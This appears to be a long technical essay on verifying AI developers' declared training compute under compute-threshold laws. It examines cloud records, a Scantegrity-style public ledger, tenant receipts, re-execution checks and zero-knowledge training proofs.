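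To support their figure, developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission can demand information, and since August 2, 2026 it can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers give developers a reason to be careful, but the Commission still has no independent record of the computing, and testing what a finished model can do won't reveal how many operations went into it. The unit that carries out evaluations had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies for any technical standards on general-purpose models, according to the European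 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

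Two more state laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). To test a compute figure, those auditors will need something to compare the developer's records with, and the obvious source is the developer's cloud provider.

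### Five records of one training run

Suppose a developer rents 16,384 H100s from a cloud provider for 78 days. The job leaves a trail of records from the order to the electricity supply.

| Record | Who controls the software | What it can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Provider | Which chips the customer could use, and when | Whether the customer used them |
| Scheduler log | Provider or customer, depending on the service | Which jobs occupied which chips | Whether a job was what its label claims |
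| Bill | Provider | Chip-hours sold | Operations performed |
| Chip telemetry | Whoever has privileged access to the machines, using the chip maker's tools | Activity of the chip's cores and memory | Which model the work was for |
| Facility meter | Operator inside the building, utility company at the boundary | Energy used | Operations performed, and their purpose |

The bill is the most familiar of these records and in one respect the most reliable, because the customer has a reason to object to hours it didn't use and the provider has a reason to charge for every hour it supplied. If the two companies deal at arm's length, neither can easily falsify the chip-hours without the other noticing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to change the technical information behind their bills. The provider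 can change that information, however, and no major provider publishes the exact procedures it uses to allocate, measure and invoice use.

Bills are also a poor measure of training compute. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the units cloud companies and job schedulers use for accounting measure nominal capacity, the performance promised on a chip's datasheet. A chip may deliver less because it overheats, develops a fault or waits for other chips, but its nominal capacity stays the same. A customer who reserves a chip for a month will usually pay the same whether the chip runs at 40% of its peak rate or sits idle.

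Even the conversion from chips to computing power depends on the convention used. Li and colleagues compared ratings based on measurements with ratings projected from datasheets, using the H100 as the standard. The two diverged by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31%, in the opposite direction, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. An auditor adding up the work of several kinds of chip would first have to choose one set of ratings.

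Telemetry comes closer to counting operations. Chips contain performance counters, small circuits that record events such as the number of instructions executed. To produce a figure for a whole training run, software must read the counters on thousands of chips, send the readings to a central store and add them up. Changing the data at any of these stages would change the total, although some changes would be easier to detect if chips signed their own readings. The total can also differ from the legal figure without any tampering, because the counters include work repeated after a crash and intermediate results recalculated to save memory. The EU excludes these recalculations from its figure.

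The utility's meter is the only instrument in the table that normally belongs to an outsider. Heim and colleagues note that power use is not simply proportional to the computing done, so an electricity reading needs careful interpretation before it can be used to estimate FLOP.

Agreement among the other records adds little evidence, because they can share a source. Li and colleagues point out that scheduling and billing in a centralised cloud use the same telemetry, which everyone simply trusts. If someone removed 2,000 chips from the inventory that both systems use, the scheduler log and the bill would still match each other.

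### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should give cloud providers a formal role in checking AI developers. Regulators depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Providers already keep relevant records for commercial reasons. Governments use other companies in this way, for instance by requiring banks to verify customers' identities and keep records of their transactions. The burden would fall on few businesses, because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

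In their proposal, a developer tells the provider what it is using the chips for, such as several small training runs instead of one large one. The provider compares this account with its own data and reports any inconsistency to the regulator. Before making enough chips available for a run above the threshold, the provider could also require proof that the developer has notified the government.

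The provider can estimate compute in two ways. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies the number of chips available to the customer by their peak rate, the time and an assumed utilisation. An "empirical" estimate uses readings from the machines, such as the activity of the chips' cores, the data moving in and out of memory, or the traffic between computers. Neither necessarily gives the compute for a single model, since the customer may have divided the chips among many jobs.

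Theoretical estimates are most useful for showing that a customer could not have crossed a threshold. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, about 13,000 chips would have to run for 90 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days therefore could not have crossed it on those chips, even at the 8-bit peak rate, and the provider can establish this without seeing any code or data. If a customer has enough chips to cross the threshold at the peak rate, whether it did so depends on utilisation. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. By the standard formula, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. A regulator that used the higher number to decide which customers to examine would miss some that could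 cross the threshold.

A provider could look for patterns that distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication among them and little traffic to the internet. They cite research on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, in which programs told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result may not carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer who wanted to disguise a training run could change its pattern, though this would probably slow the run.

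Providers ordinarily can't inspect their customers' code, data or training settings, and cloud contracts are designed to prevent them from doing so. A provider may know that 16,384 chips were busy for 78 days without knowing whether they trained one model or six. It also can't see what the developer does elsewhere. If a developer trained one model in four stages with four providers, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no provider would have a record of more than 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report in a standard form so that regulators can combine the records. They want each provider to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer with enough chips for a very large run may deserve attention even if it leaves that provider early.

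The provider and the developer may also be the same company. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in its own data centres with its own scheduler and storage system, so there was no outside provider to consult. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover such internal use. The company would then have to keep records, but the record keeper would still not be independent of the developer.

Separate companies may have close ties too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three investors also supply computing power to the companies they backed. They can therefore gain from a model's success as well as from renting out chips. This doesn't mean that they would falsify records, but it weakens the usual reason to trust a bill, which is that the buyer and seller have opposing interests. A provider's records are therefore a useful check only if the developer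 is acting without the provider's help.

The United States took a step towards this kind of reporting in 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It called for cloud providers to tell the Department of Commerce when foreign customers trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not when domestic customers did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Metering that the customer can check

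Computer scientists have long worked on the related problem of how a cloud customer can check a bill. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services* (2011), Sekar and Maniatis argue that customers should be able to confirm that their programs physically consumed the resources billed, and that this consumption was justified under a policy both sides had agreed. An inefficient provider might otherwise charge for processor time that its own software wasted.

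*Towards Verifiable Resource Accounting for Outsourced Computation* (Chen, Maniatis and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype called ALIBI, which placed a small monitoring program underneath the provider's own software. The program measured how much memory and how many processor cycles each customer received, and reported this directly to the customer. The measurements could then be correct even if the provider's much larger software platform contained errors.

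ALIBI reduces how much software people must trust, but it is not software-independent, because customers have no separate record to compare with the monitor's readings. The prototype measured ordinary processors and memory. Processor cycles would be a poor guide to AI training, where specialised chips do most of the arithmetic.

Li and colleagues study how to meter AI chips that belong to many owners, where no single operator's telemetry can serve as the common record. They calculate a physical limit for each site and reject any bill above it. In their trial on ten servers in Shanghai, the equipment was rated at 59.5 units. Over 720 hours at 78% load, it could have supplied at most about 33,400 unit-hours, and the bill was for 33,000.

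They combine this limit with spot checks, which must be frequent enough to make exaggeration unprofitable. In simplified form, if overstating capacity would earn an owner $1,000 and getting caught would cost $50,000, the owner expects to lose money once the chance of detection exceeds 2%. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the cheat's gain, which could be very large and hard to determine for a developer trying to avoid regulation of a valuable model.

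All this work protects buyers against sellers who overstate how much computing they supplied. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold has an incentive to understate how much it used. A physical limit would expose the Shanghai site if it billed for 40,000 unit-hours, but it would not expose a false declaration of 20,000, however much work the chips had done.

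## What would a public ledger of compute built like Scantegrity prove?

A cloud provider could treat its chip-hours as Scantegrity's officials treat votes, by committing to its records, publishing totals that anyone can recompute, and opening a random sample. The following ledger is an invented example that resembles Scantegrity as closely as possible. It adds commitments and random checks to the kind of workload registry that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes.

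Suppose the provider owns 2,000 H100 chips and keeps records for 30 days, which covers 1,440,000 chip-hours. At the end of each hour, its software writes one row for each chip.

| Chip | Hour | Customer | Run | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Day 3, 14:00–15:00 | 8 | 17 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0418 | Day 3, 14:00–15:00 | 8 | 17 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0419 | Day 3, 14:00–15:00 | none | idle | 0 |

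A chip running at 400 trillion operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A developer declared 4 × 10²³ FLOP for run 17, so the run takes up about 278,000 rows (1,000 chips for 278 hours). Other customers have 900,000 rows, and the remaining 262,000 are marked idle.

The provider publishes a commitment to each row at the end of the hour and the total for each run at the end of the month. Dice rolled in public then select 500 rows for the provider to open. If 1% of the rows are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The sample can be smaller if more rows are false. If the developer secretly used all the "idle" chips, 18% of the rows are false, and a sample of 23 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

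### The arithmetic carries over

Cryptocurrency exchanges already publish totals in a similar way to convince customers that they can repay all deposits. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes a design by Maxwell and Todd that stores customers' balances in a Merkle tree. Each point where two branches meet holds a hash and the sum of the amounts below it. In the compute ledger, two rows of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations would add up to 2.88 × 10¹⁸. After 21 rounds of pairing, the root would hold the total for the month.

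The provider could let outsiders check the sum by publishing all the amounts and hiding only the customers' names. *LPOR* (2026), another proposal for exchanges, relies on this kind of open checking. Anyone can recompute the total, and one honest person who does so is enough to expose a false sum. The design also rules out negative amounts, because otherwise a provider could add a row of −10²³ operations to cancel out real work.

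If the amounts were confidential, the provider could publish a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden rows add up to the total, without revealing anything else. Binance, a large exchange, does this for its customers' balances. According to Mohamed and Karame, the proof reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute for every 700 customers. At that rate, 1,440,000 rows would take about 34 hours, which is manageable for a monthly ledger.

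So the ledger does reproduce part of Scantegrity's guarantee. Even if the provider's accounting software is full of faults, anyone with a copy of the published data can use their own program to find a wrong sum or a row that changed after publication. Some false rows would also be obvious from their contents. For example, an H100 can't perform more than about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, and the ledger should not list the same chip twice for the same hour. But both of these errors make the total too high.

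### An opened row contains only what the provider wrote

The figure of 0.66% is the chance that the auditor opens no false row. To catch the provider, the auditor must also recognise a false row on seeing it. If d is the share of false rows, n the number opened and r the chance of recognising a false one, the provider escapes with probability

(1 − d × r)ⁿ

With d = 1% and n = 500, the provider has a 0.66% chance of escaping if the auditor always recognises a false row, and a 61% chance if the auditor recognises one in ten. If the auditor has nothing to compare the rows with, r is zero and the provider always escapes, even if the auditor opens all 1,440,000 rows.

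In Scantegrity, r is high because people can compare the opened codes with those on paper ballots. The ledger's row for chip 0417 lists 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations for run 17, but the auditor has no separate record of what the chip did.

More detailed records don't solve this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that contains, for each recorded step, a list of the documents used and a commitment to the model's parameters after the step. An auditor can check that these records are intact and trace them from the data to the finished model. According to the paper, these checks do not independently verify that the training was carried out correctly.

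Omitted rows are even harder to find. Suppose the provider has 2,200 chips and leaves 200 out of the ledger. In 30 days, those 200 chips could perform 2.1 × 10²³ operations, more than half of the declared run. The dice can only select rows in the ledger, so no sample, however large, would reveal the missing chips.

### The missing counterparts

| Scantegrity | Compute ledger |
|---|---|
| Officials commit to the codes before anyone votes | Provider commits to each row after the work |
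| Anyone can recompute the tally | Anyone can recompute the totals |
| Coin flips choose what officials open | Dice choose what the provider opens |
| Voters see their codes and keep receipts | The customer who sees the work is the developer under audit |
| A voter register limits who can vote | The provider supplies the list of chips |
| Paper ballots survive | The operations leave no lasting object |
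| People can count the ballots again | Nobody can measure a past hour again |

Voters know what their own entries should be, and most have no reason to help the officials cheat. In a compute ledger, the developer is the only customer who knows what run 17 involved, and it may want a false total. Tople, Park and colleagues note in *VeriCount* that cloud providers and their clients both have incentives to manipulate claims about resource use.

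Even an honest customer may be unable to confirm an entry. According to *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud*, providers take their own measurements, and customers lack a trusted meter like those utilities commonly provide. The entry could instead come from a separate processor, like the one in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which tracks the computation behind each intermediate result and passes the figure on in a "receipt". The auditor would then have to trust that processor.

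The voter register limits how many votes officials can invent, since each vote needs a name on the published list. The compute ledger lacks this protection because the provider decides which chips to list. An auditor would need a register of chips from another source, such as the companies that made or sold them.

Officials can also recount the paper ballots if the electronic records are in doubt. Chaum and colleagues propose a slow-reacting ink that hides the codes after about 15 minutes, so that people can recount the ballots without learning any voter's codes. A finished model is a poor substitute for paper ballots because it doesn't record how many operations went into it.

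Copies of the model saved during training come closer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that built-in software on each chip save a snapshot of the model's parameters at random moments, along with a hash. Snapshots are useful because a developer would probably find it very hard to invent a different training history that leads to exactly the same parameters. Inspectors would select physical chips instead of rows in a ledger. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence of 10²⁵ FLOP of forbidden training within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

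Under this scheme, inspectors could still check a chip whose row was left out of the ledger, but not a chip missing from their list, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips through the supply chain. The inspectors must also be able to tell whether someone has tampered with the software that takes the snapshots.

A separate problem is that a chip's past activity cannot be measured a second time. After the Takoma Park election, people counted the paper ballots and found votes that the scanners had missed. No one can go back and measure what chip 0417 was doing at 14:00 on day 3, because its memory now holds other data and the electricity it used is gone. An auditor could rerun part of the job, but that would not show what else the chip did at the time.

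An independent record therefore has to be made while the chips are working, and the operator must not be able to change it afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes and times for all data entering and leaving a data centre. If an auditor later asks about a job, the operator must show that the job matches the recorded traffic. An electricity meter could also provide a record. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies how much covert work a meter could rule out. It has to assume that the auditor trusts the meter and that the declared work really ran, which a meter alone can't confirm.

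Even a weak witness could make the random checks useful, because opening rows takes little work. If 1% of the rows were false and the witness exposed only one in ten of those, the auditor could open 4,603 rows instead of 500 and still have a 99% chance of catching at least one. False alarms would limit this approach. If the witness also wrongly flagged 1% of the honest rows, the sample would produce about 46 false alarms and five correct flags, with no easy way to tell them apart.

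### Receipts from the other tenants

The provider's other tenants, who had nothing to do with run 17, may be the closest substitute for voters. Each could hold a signed receipt for the chip-hours it rented. If the provider hid some of the developer's work under another tenant's name, that tenant could use its receipt to show the ledger was wrong.

In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed receipts of this kind for people who pay to use AI models by the token. Before a provider runs a request, the provider and the broker that passed it on both sign a record of the handover, and each keeps a copy. The auditor requires exactly one billed receipt for each signed handover. If the bill leaves out a request, either company can reveal the gap by submitting its copy. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that used validly signed data. But the security proof covers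 only the records that reach the auditor. If neither company reports a request and it appears in no other record, the auditor will not know that it is missing.

Applied to the compute ledger, receipts would place an upper limit on the developer's use:

developer's chip-hours ≤ K − R

K is the total number of chip-hours available, and R is the number for which honest tenants hold receipts. In the example, K is 1,440,000 and R is 900,000, so the developer could have used at most 540,000.

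This can be enough to answer a legal question. At the 8-bit peak rate, the whole site could perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 540,000 chip-hours without receipts could supply at most 3.8 × 10²⁴. An auditor who trusted both K and the tenants could therefore rule out a run above the threshold at that site during that month, but could not confirm the declared figure of 4 × 10²³. If the developer had used all the idle chips at its usual rate, it would have performed 7.8 × 10²³ operations, and no tenant's receipt would contradict the ledger.

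Scantegrity handles the equivalent problem by letting people audit leftover ballots, which are still blank when someone checks them, but an idle chip-hour leaves nothing to examine afterward.

The provider's own work creates the same gap, because no outside tenant could hold a receipt for it. According to a transcript published by Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, its chief financial officer expected about half or slightly more of its machine-learning compute that year to go to its cloud business. Even if every cloud customer were honest and kept perfect records, R could therefore be only about half of K. If a developer uses its whole data centre itself, no tenants hold receipts at all.

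Receipts may also overstate what tenants used. A tenant could rent a chip for an hour and leave it idle for half that time, while the provider secretly gave the idle half to the developer. *BitBill* (Chen and Chen, 2014) addresses the related problem of a provider selling the same resource twice. It proposes that tenants and the provider keep a joint ledger. Each participant announces the resources it supplies or uses, and computers compete to solve a puzzle before adding the next batch of entries, as in Bitcoin. If the provider sells one machine to two tenants, everyone can see the conflicting entries.

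Chen and Chen tested BitBill only in simulations, and it relies on other tools to measure what tenants use. BitBill is also secure only if honest participants control more computing power than dishonest ones. That condition is hard to satisfy when the suspect may be the company that owns the data centre.

Collusion is the most serious weakness. Mohamed and Karame describe an exchange that owes more than it can repay and secretly agrees with a customer, Alice, to list her balance as zero. Alice promises not to check the published data, and in return she can withdraw her money before other customers. She can still check later and claim to be a victim. Earlier researchers had argued that checks by as few as 0.05% of customers could be enough, but this assumes that people check at random. Alice has agreed not to check, and an exchange may be able to predict who else won't.

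In the compute ledger, the developer has Alice's role, and it is the customer who gains most from missing entries. Another tenant could also help the developer by signing for chips that the developer used. If a tenant with 300,000 chip-hours on its receipts did this, the developer could have used up to 840,000 chip-hours while the auditor believed it had used at most 540,000.

Mohamed and Karame's solution is to require a customer's signature for every change to a balance. Alice would have to sign away her money to help the exchange, and could not later claim that it had cheated her. This wouldn't deter a developer, which has already received the computing and loses nothing by signing a record that understates its use. The exchange also starts each period with the previous balances, so a change without a signature is evidence of tampering. Each chip-hour is new, so a compute ledger has no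 earlier entry to compare it with.

### How the ledger measures up

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the checking of AI rules into four subgoals. It starts from the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries' nuclear declarations are both correct and complete, and splits each of these two tasks further for AI.

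| Subgoal | Ledger alone | With receipts from honest tenants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: Declared uses are accurate | Fixes the declaration, but does not show that the work took place | Confirms who rented other chips, not what the developer ran |
| 1.B: Declared uses, if accurate, follow the rules | Anyone can compare the total with a threshold | No further evidence |
| 2.A: Known clusters did no undeclared work | Can reveal duplicate entries | Limits the developer to chip-hours without receipts |
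| 2.B: There are no hidden clusters | No evidence | No evidence |

The ledger works best for 1.B, where the auditor assumes the declaration is accurate and only has to apply the rule. If the rule limits the number of operations, this is simple arithmetic.

For 2.A, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip-hours measured at the site with the number that the declared work should have needed:

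chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

If the auditor assumes 45% utilisation, the declared 4 × 10²³ FLOP account for about 250,000 of run 17's 278,000 chip-hours, leaving 28,000 unexplained. At 40%, the declared FLOP account for all 278,000. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have set it up. An auditor who assumes too high a figure could suspect an honest developer, while one who assumes too low a figure could miss covert work. The method also requires a trustworthy count of active chip-hours and separate evidence that the declared operations took place, and the ledger provides neither.

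Baker and colleagues argue that a checking system is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheat will choose the easiest way around it. An auditor with a 99% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three subgoals would still miss a model trained in a hidden cluster if the auditor had no way to find such clusters. The rule is approximate because a hidden cluster may cost too much to build, and a cheat might combine small violations of several kinds.

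A developer needs only 1.A to show that it did work it had promised to do. To show that it used no more than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, it must also rule out further work on the same chips and on any others it could use. Laws with compute thresholds depend on this second kind of claim.

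## Can a declared training run be checked by re-running it or by a cryptographic proof?

An auditor who opens a row of the compute ledger has nothing to compare it with. Re-execution, or running part of a declared computation again, provides a comparison. A training run consists of many steps, and in each one the developer's software passes a batch of data through the model and adjusts the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone with the earlier weights, the batch and the code can repeat the step and check whether it produces the recorded weights.

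Suppose a developer declares 4 × 10²³ FLOP for a run of 100,000 steps, or 4 × 10¹⁸ per step. The developer saves a snapshot of the weights every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 100 segments, and commits to the snapshots, the data and the code. The auditor picks segments at random and re-runs them. If ten segments are false, re-running three gives the auditor a 27% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor must re-run 25 segments, a quarter of the original computation.

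### Checking the data behind a model

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021. They called it "proof-of-learning" and meant it to settle disputes over who owned a model, by having the owner show that it had done the work of training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, described a harder check, "proof-of-training-data", in which the developer must show exactly which data produced the model. An auditor who knows the data can also work out the compute.

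A government that re-ran every model in full would need as much computing as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a cheap test that an auditor could apply to every segment, so that only suspicious segments would need re-execution. Their test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d, they measure

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

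Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer used d in segment 7, memorisation should peak in the snapshot at the end of that segment and then fade.

They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and simulated several kinds of fraud. In one, the snapshots switched halfway from one training run to another. The weights jumped at that point, and the model had not memorized data from the earlier segments. Inventing intermediate snapshots to smooth out the jump didn't hide the switch, because the invented snapshots lacked the usual memorization peaks. The test could also distinguish an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data. Sampling 1% of the data was enough, and the test used about 1.3% of the original training compute, plus any re-execution.

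The test is much less effective at detecting added data. This is a serious weakness because a developer can understate compute by training on more data than it declares. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to a segment, the memorisation results did not change, because an auditor can't test undisclosed text. The weights moved further than usual in that segment, which would give the auditor a reason to re-run it, but a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected.

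A developer could also invent a false history that ends at the real model, for example by starting from weights already close to it. Choi and colleagues prevent this by hashing the dataset and using the result to generate both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Any change to the data then changes both, so the developer can't pick a convenient starting point. This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data don't exist before training starts. The method also requires the developer to show an auditor its data, weights and code.

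### Different chips give different weights

Honestly re-running a training run often produces slightly different weights, because computers round after each operation, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders. In tests of finished models, *EigenAI* (2026) found that two machines with H100 chips always gave identical results, while an H100 and an older A100 never did.

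An auditor can allow for small differences, as Choi and colleagues do, but a cheat can exploit that allowance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences instead. In their method, the developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Two chips then usually agree, but occasionally one rounds up where the other rounds down, so the developer logs its rounding decisions and the auditor copies them where the two chips might disagree.

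With these logs, three types of NVIDIA chip produced exactly the same weights. If the auditor's final hash still differs from the developer's, they can search their Merkle trees for the first step where they disagree. In a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step.

The logs are the main drawback. They took up 18–20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91–96 MB for ResNet-50, an image model. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so at that rate, training GPT-2 on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on would produce about 600 petabytes of logs. Training also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

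Researchers have since found ways to do without the logs. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) return to using a tolerance, but apply it to gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. They measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips and reject anything outside that range. By their figures, the rounding logs would need 1,149 times as much storage and add 4.75 times as much computing. Their method adds 14.3% overhead to training when a committee of five re-runs 5% of the steps.

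Su and colleagues also simulated a provider that secretly nudges a model towards chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases against a version of the memorisation test and in none against their own method. But their method covers only post-training, in which a company adapts an existing model, and requires most of the committee to be honest.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) returned to exact matches in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop and get the same result to the last bit. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so many people each check a few steps. This resembles how voters share the work of checking receipts in Scantegrity, but it depends on Gensyn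 having published all its data and code, which most commercial developers would not do.

Large developers may be able to make their training repeatable too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, has a training system that is repeatable end to end. It also cites work where fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, by about 20%. Where exact repetition isn't possible, *SciCheck* (2026) has the auditor decide how much mismatch to allow by re-running segments of the auditor's own training run.

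*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the auditor's work further. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and replays about 1% of the steps during training. It worked on models of up to 2 billion parameters, lengthened training by at most 19%, and caught added data that the memorisation test missed. But in the practical version, the program that signs the record runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code but still have to assume that the developer can't copy or alter it, so this version is not software-independent.

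With exact replay, an auditor whose own software works will recognise any false step in the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Re-execution also can't account for the chip-hours that the ledger lists as "idle".

### Proving a run without revealing the model

A developer may refuse to show its weights and data to an auditor, especially one who works for a rival government. A zero-knowledge proof could let the auditor check the training run while keeping both hidden.

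Cryptographic proofs already exist for small AI computations. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), current systems can prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that the steps of a fine-tuning run followed the committed data. They can also combine the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a run. But they are slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters.

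Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the systems first convert the model's numbers to a simpler format. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for instance, guarantees only that training followed the rules within tolerances for this kind of approximation.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at a factor of about 500,000. If that factor applied to a training run costing $100 million, the proof would cost about $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could cut the developer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. They have measured parts of that overhead but have not built the system.

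The design covers pre-training, the main training run of a language model. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification, which stays private, lists every operation, the number formats and the order of additions.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each step would add 756 hashes to a public chain in which every entry depends on the one before. A network tap also hashes the messages between servers. The auditor commits to a secret random number before the run and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. This number determines which steps and values the developer must prove.

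To answer a challenge, the developer loads the stored weights for that step, repeats the step on its own chips and gives the results to a public checking program. The program runs inside a zkVM, software that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly. For each selected value, the program confirms that the value matches the hash published during training, then recalculates it from its inputs, which must match their own hashes.

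The recalculation uses the same arithmetic as the chips, which multiply numbers in the 16-bit BF16 format and keep running totals in the more precise 32-bit FP32 format. For each multiplication and addition, the proof must satisfy about 90 small equations that describe how the chip rounds. In one matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, each output number requires 16,384 multiplications and additions, or about 1.5 million equations. The multiplication produces 33.6 million output numbers, so checking all of them would require about 5 × 10¹³ equations. The auditor picks 4,605 of them at random, which reduces this to about 7 × 10⁹ equations. If at least 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

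The finished proof is about 200 KB, and an auditor can check it on a laptop in milliseconds. The design resembles Scantegrity in that an outsider can check the results with a public program, without having to trust the developer's training software.

Two further proofs concern the start of the run and its total. In the "genesis proof", the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full step on them from the declared starting weights. For the total, each later proof carries a running count:

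FLOP so far = FLOP before this step + FLOP in this step

The program rejects any step that would take the count above the declared maximum. In the 4 × 10²³ FLOP example, the count would reach 2 × 10²³ after 50,000 steps.

### What the estimates leave open

The estimates assume a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
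| Making the chips' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s |
| Hashing results during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Storing weights for 100 steps (81 TB) | Below 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the answers to challenges | About 0.33% | Estimate for one mix of challenges |
| Total | About 2–10% | Estimate |

The largest overhead depends on how much text the model processes at once. It was 1.6% for 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for 8,192, so longer texts would probably raise it further. The measurements also left out a common way of training large models, in which the eight chips of a server share the work of each layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found repeatable settings for this method, but these cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% or more. The team expects custom software to solve the problem.

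They estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 counting from June 2026. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights, in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody had done this for a full language model. The first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Failure could mean redesigning the whole protocol.

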